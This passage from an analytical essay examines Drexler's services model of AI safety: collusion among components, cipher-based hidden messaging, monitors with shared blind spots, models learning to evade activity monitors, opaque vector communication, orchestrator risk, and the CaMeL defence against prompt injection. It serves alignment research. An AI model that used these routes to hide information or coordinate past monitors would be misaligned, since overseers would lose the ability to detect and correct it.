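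Lindsey's reasons for the change bear on Section 9. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Drexler hoped that people could observe components from the outside and leave their internals largely unread. Developers are now turning to those internals partly because outside observation has become less informative.

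### Representations that hide information

Drexler limits the method in 9.6 to representations that are "not adversarially opaque". A simple cipher shows why he needs the condition. Suppose one component wants to send another a secret bit $S$, and the two share a random bit $K$. The sender transmits

$$Z = S \oplus K,$$

which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Whatever the secret is, $Z$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Hence $I(S;Z) = 0$, and no network can recover the secret from the message alone, however large it is or however long people train it. The receiver recovers it immediately, because $Z \oplus K = S$. To catch this, people would need to examine what both components hold as well as what passes between them.

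Information can also become hard to find without a cipher or any intent to deceive. In the Google run, penalizing what the model wrote was enough to make it mention fewer of its hacks. Training a model against a monitor of its internal activity might similarly teach it to represent the same information in a form that the monitor does not detect.

Critics of Drexler's approach worry that sufficiently capable components may deliberately cooperate to hide information from people, which would make checks between components fail. Drexler discusses this "familiar objection" in Section 20.

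### Whether varied components would expose one another

Drexler replies that collusion succeeds only under particular conditions, which designers can avoid. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly, can see each other's actions and all know this, and when it can survive a few defections. Designers can reverse these conditions by, for example, giving the systems opposed objectives, no memory of earlier problems and only the information each task requires. They can also add critics, any one of which could expose a deception. He argues that good engineering favours most of these choices anyway, because diverse proposals and critics improve the answers.

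*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument and adds limits on communication, so that information flows only through a sparse set of channels. Drexler is also slightly more careful in this version. He writes that a critic "might" disrupt collusion, where in 2019 he wrote "could", and in the summary he describes building on imperfect alignment in the individual systems. In both versions, he assumes that developers can control what information each system receives. His argument therefore depends on estimating what a capable model can infer from its inputs, which is difficult.

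In a footnote to Section 20, Drexler also considers an extreme case in which every superintelligent system infers that others like it exist and concludes, without communicating, that it should cooperate with them. He answers that systems this capable would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including judges and competitors with opposed roles, and would see that joint deception was risky or infeasible. He agrees with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the case for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions.

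Drexler's own case depends on how independent the critics really are. Suppose that each of $k$ critics notices a deception with probability $p$, and that their failures are independent. All of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. With ten critics that each notice half of all deceptions, this is $1/1024$, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that in a fraction $c$ of cases the critics share a blind spot, or a reason to stay silent, so that all of them fail together. The chance that a deception gets through becomes

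$$c + (1-c)(1-p)^k,$$

which is never less than $c$. If $c$ is 10%, a deception gets through at least 10% of the time, whether there are ten critics or ten thousand.

Giving copies of one model different roles may do little to reduce $c$. The copies share whatever blind spots the model acquired in training, even if one is told to act as a critic. Drexler lists shared histories among the conditions that help collusion, so using one model in every role, which his open agency model permits, gives up part of the protection that Section 20 relies on. Research on subliminal learning mostly supports his preference for diversity, since hidden signals usually pass more easily between similar models. But Draganov and colleagues achieved transfer between model families, which suggests that using models from different families reduces the problem without removing it.

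Current practice is less diverse than Drexler describes. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of AI companies' internal agents, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use and would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control. Such evaluators could also estimate $c$ by planting known deceptions and counting how often all the monitors miss the same one. The estimate might be too low, because a capable model could deceive in ways the evaluators had not thought of.

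## Can such a system be both competitive and safe?

Even if Drexler's controls work, developers might not build systems that use them. Richard Ngo, who discussed the services model with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

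### Interfaces that people can understand

Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it passes work to the others. He did not object to modules themselves. He used his own essay as an example. While writing it, he held and constantly revised an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the text, or what the first would send to the second.

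He expected systems restricted to cognitive structures people understand to lose to systems that learn their own, because people do not know how the best structures work. But without that restriction, "service" means very little. Each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

Shah drew a similar conclusion from the history of deep learning. End-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on its final result, had outperformed structured design in computer vision and language processing, and was starting to do so in robotics. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches tend to need less computing power. But once someone could build a unified agent, he expected it to do better than the services at most tasks.

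In Section 17, Drexler accepted that end-to-end training produces black boxes, and that if it scaled to very broad abilities, developers might lose the separate parts they test and control. He doubted it would scale that far. He asked what inputs, architecture and objective could train one system to converse, drive and do AI research, when researchers struggled to transfer learning even between similar games. He also thought separate components would make systems more robust. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so it would do better to consult a broader model of human behaviour.

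Section 38 adds a comparison with companies, whose chemists, accountants and engineers can train separately because their fields depend little on one another. A black box that did all their work would have to reproduce this division of labour internally, where nobody could see it.

Language models have largely answered the question in Section 17. Predicting text is a single objective that covers conversation, programming and a good deal of chemistry, and one network trained on it also learns about playgrounds. Section 38 has held up better, since a general model may still gain from delegating work. But Drexler's most striking example there is a mixture-of-experts translation network in which no person chose what each of the thousands of experts would do. The example supports specialisation, but also Ngo's view that the most effective divisions of labour are learned.

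### Whether AI has become more modular

In 2023 Drexler wrote that the spread of toolchains and mixed sets of models fitted Section 38, although single models had become very broad. By 2026 he wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that multi-component systems "have become dominant". As evidence he cites a February 2024 text from Berkeley AI Research, which said only that such systems increasingly obtained the best results.

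Drexler's essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) has a longer list of products and savings, but the list is one AI system's summary of another's report. He says he did not verify it and asks readers not to cite the details as facts. AI models do call tools and other models, but neither essay measures how much of the work is now done this way.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* also makes an economic argument. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters $N$ times the amount of training text. Since the best amount of text grows in proportion to $N$, the total grows as $N^2$. A budget that trains one model of size $N$ can therefore train $k$ models of size $N/\sqrt{k}$, which together have

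$$k \cdot \frac{N}{\sqrt{k}} = \sqrt{k}\,N$$

parameters. The budget for one model of 500 billion parameters would pay for 100 models of 50 billion, with ten times as many parameters in total.

This overstates the gain if the specialists have to learn many of the same things. Suppose each of the 100 models needs 45 billion parameters for language and general knowledge, leaving 5 billion for its specialty. The set then holds $45 + 100 \times 5 = 545$ billion parameters of distinct content, hardly more than the single model. If the shared knowledge needs only 10 billion, the total is 4,010 billion. Drexler acknowledges other difficulties, such as finding experts to prepare the training data and keeping track of context as work moves between models. He expects AI assistance to reduce both.

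*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) objected that the 2019 report had neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers now adapt to many tasks. The report had left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In the discussion of the post, one critic went further and argued that AI had become more unified. The critic said that three big laboratories had three big models, and that the copies of GPT-4 shared the same memories and nearly the same values, with no factions among them. The post's author replied that these copies did not plan or coordinate with one another, and that each was a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described.

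They were describing different aspects of the same situation. Companies use one set of weights for many separate jobs. Because the jobs are separate, people can still observe and restrict each one, but copies of the same weights are poor checks on one another.

### When several agents beat one

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether dividing work among several agents helps. They compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, using three families of language models, and gave every setup the same tools and a standard token budget.

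The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can investigate different questions in parallel, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. This fits Ngo's point that many complex tasks do not split into separable parts.

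Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern persists, better models will make teams worth using on fewer existing tasks, although they will also lead people to attempt harder ones. The study used models from 2025, so the threshold may have changed.

Reliability also depended on how the agents were organised. Errors grew about 17-fold when agents worked independently, but only about fourfold under a central coordinator. This favours structure, though central coordination also makes the system depend more on the coordinator.

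These experiments do not settle the dispute about readable interfaces, because the agents in every team exchanged text. A relevant test would compare models that exchange text with models that exchange something people cannot read.

### Models that exchange vectors

A language model represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. To communicate with another model, it normally converts its results into words, which the other model converts back into vectors. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Tianyu Fu and colleagues bypassed this step by training a small network to translate the vectors one model stores while reading into a form a second model can use, and to merge them with the second model's own. This was roughly 3% to 5% more accurate than communicating in text and about twice as fast. *The Latent Space*, a 2026 survey of research on computing with such vectors, lists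 collaboration among their uses.

So Ngo was right that readable interfaces have drawbacks, but in this test they reduced accuracy only slightly. A company might well accept that loss in return for messages its staff can check. The loss of speed may be harder to accept where models exchange messages constantly.

Vectors can also carry far more than words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. In *LLMs and Beyond* (2025), whose subtitle is "All Roads Lead to Latent Space", Drexler calculates that a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for more than $10^{20}$ vectors that are clearly distinct from one another. Choosing one of them conveys

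$$\log_2 10^{20} \approx 66 \text{ bits},$$

nearly as much as four tokens, and models can exchange many vectors at once. Developers who want to limit what components tell each other would therefore be replacing a narrow channel with a much wider one.

Drexler nevertheless expects this change. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he predicts that models will pass "semantic vectors rather than token sequences", and a few paragraphs later he describes a future of distributed capabilities with "interfaces explicit". But an explicit interface may not be readable, because developers may know which model sent a message, which received it and how large it was, without knowing what it meant.

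This is enough for some of the controls in Section 9. Developers can still restrict what each component receives and observe which services it calls. They may also learn where a vector came from, since *LLMs and Beyond* proposes stores of knowledge in which each bundle of vectors links back to its sources. But Drexler's open agency model also needs plans that people can read, which this doesn't provide.

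One way to reconcile competitiveness with safety is to let models exchange vectors while they work and require text wherever a person has to make a decision. People would then have to treat each group of models that exchanges vectors as a single opaque component. Tools that translate vectors into words would help, but not reliably.

### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Limiting each component may not limit the system, even when every interface is readable. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let $S = A \oplus B$, the same operation as in the earlier cipher example.

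| $A$ | $B$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

As in the cipher, either bit alone gives no information about $S$, but the two together determine it:

$$I(S;A) = 0, \qquad I(S;B) = 0, \qquad I(S;A,B) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

If one component receives $A$ and another receives $B$, an auditor who examines them separately will correctly find that neither has any information about $S$. Once both pass their bits to a third component, it can compute $S$. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits what a system can reveal to what its components collectively receive.

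Testing larger groups of components does not necessarily help. If $S = A_1 \oplus A_2 \oplus \dots \oplus A_n$, any $n-1$ of the bits still give no information about $S$. An auditor could therefore examine every group except the full set and find nothing.

In a more ordinary case, one service at a company stores medical records under employee numbers, and another stores the list of names and numbers. Neither service holds enough information to identify who is ill, but a component that can query both can find out.

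Drexler's point in 9.4 that a component cannot pass on information it lacks still holds here, since neither service passed on anybody's diagnosis. The diagnosis became available only when something combined their answers. Developers therefore need rules about combining information, and they need to be especially careful with any component that can draw on all the others.

### The component that directs the others

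Ngo accepted that developers could train many services to pursue only their assigned tasks, but he was much less sure about an overseer that allocates work to the other services on a large scale. The overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning ability, and developers would probably have to train it on very long tasks so that it learned to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it came to pursue a goal of its own, it could use all the other services for that goal, even if each of them was safe.

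Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services, and Shah replied that he would argue the same. Shah added that if services did become goal-oriented over the long term, people could still monitor which other services they called and limit the information they received, but the danger would be real. Both agreed that the question then becomes how well a divided overseer would compete with a unified one. Evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests that a divided overseer might do badly at an overseer's work, because each step in a long plan depends on earlier ones.

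They also disagreed about whether people would stay in charge. Ngo expected companies to remove human executives who could no longer improve on an AI system's advice. Shah thought people would keep making the important decisions, since checking a plan takes little time when AI has done most of the work. He compared this to following a navigation app while making sure it does not choose a closed road. Ngo answered that this would make people like a board of directors, with the AI system as chief executive. Boards have real power, but they depend on the chief executive for much of what they know.

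By 2025 Drexler was describing a similar risk. He wrote in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that a model specialised in orchestration could direct "enormous AI resources" while having minimal capabilities itself. He suggested filtering what such a model learns and giving it only selective access to outside resources. But the model needs enough knowledge of the world to choose sensibly among specialists, and a capable model can infer much of what developers leave out.

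Drexler had already warned in Section 11.7 of his 2019 report that stable, optimised components can form fully general mechanisms, so some arrangements could behave in harmful and unexpected ways. He expects developers to notice and avoid such arrangements, which he considers easier than confining a self-modifying agent. This expectation depends on the first failures being small enough to learn from, which he argues for in Section 35.

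Section 14.8 calls for research into how to design stable and transparent systems and how agent-like behaviour might emerge from them. It also notes that people may deliberately build agents with open-ended goals. In Section 12.10, Drexler thinks it likely that someone will build a unified agent "unless actively prevented", since many people want to.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which protects AI agents from prompt injection by enforcing rules on how data flows across the whole system. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping that an agent will read and obey them. CaMeL's designers assumed that an attacker may gain control of any model that reads untrusted text, and they did not try to train a model that always resists.

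Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document that he requested, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. CaMeL divides the job as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address, but cannot use any tools.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the steps and records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
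4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy and stops if the policy forbids the transfer.

Text in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model finishes writing the program before any model reads the notes. The notes might still contain a false address, but the interpreter would block the email if the policy did not allow that address to receive the document. These guarantees hold whatever the second model does, if the interpreter works correctly. This is close to what Drexler proposed in Section 9, since people can rely on the restrictions without understanding either model.

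The interpreter also partly addresses the problem of combined information. It tracks that a result came from both $A$ and $B$, so a policy can forbid sending it out. But somebody first has to realise that this combination is dangerous and write the rule.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the answer is true. If a malicious document leads the second model to write a misleading summary, no forbidden transfer takes place, and the user may believe it. Some information can also leak indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run. If the policy requires users to approve too many actions, they may stop reading the requests.

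The planning model is still the kind of director that worried Ngo. CaMeL keeps outsiders from influencing it and checks the actions it requests, but does not ensure that its plans are good. A planning model with its own goals could still do harm through actions the policy permits.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Many businesses would accept this modest loss in performance for an assistant that handles their email and payments. But the tasks are short, and people can write down in advance which data transfers they allow. Such a policy would be much harder to write for a system that runs a research programme for months.

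### Whether one part contains the whole problem

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, doubted that any division into services would help. In a 2022 review of alignment proposals, he argued that either the services would "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and so be irrelevant, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)". He presented this as a reply to an imaginary version of Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

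Soares presents a starker version of Ngo's dilemma. Ngo described a trade-off that better engineering might improve, but Soares expects a sudden change. He thinks an AI system's abilities will at some point begin to generalise very widely while its alignment does not, so safeguards that worked before will stop working. He also expects unified systems to reach that point and "end the world" before people working with separate services can prevent it.

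Drexler replied in a comment that Soares had confused the services model with Drexler's separate argument about collusion. That argument relies on conditions such as opposed roles and does not assume limited intelligence.

The reply deals with the first half of Soares's dilemma, because the components do not have to be weak. On the second half, Drexler in effect accepts that a component may be both highly capable and badly aligned, and relies on the other components to expose it. Whether that works depends on how independent the components are. The reply also leaves open what happens if someone else builds a unified agent first. Drexler answers in Section 32 of the 2019 report that people could use advanced services to prepare strong defences before such agents appear, but this requires the services to arrive early enough.
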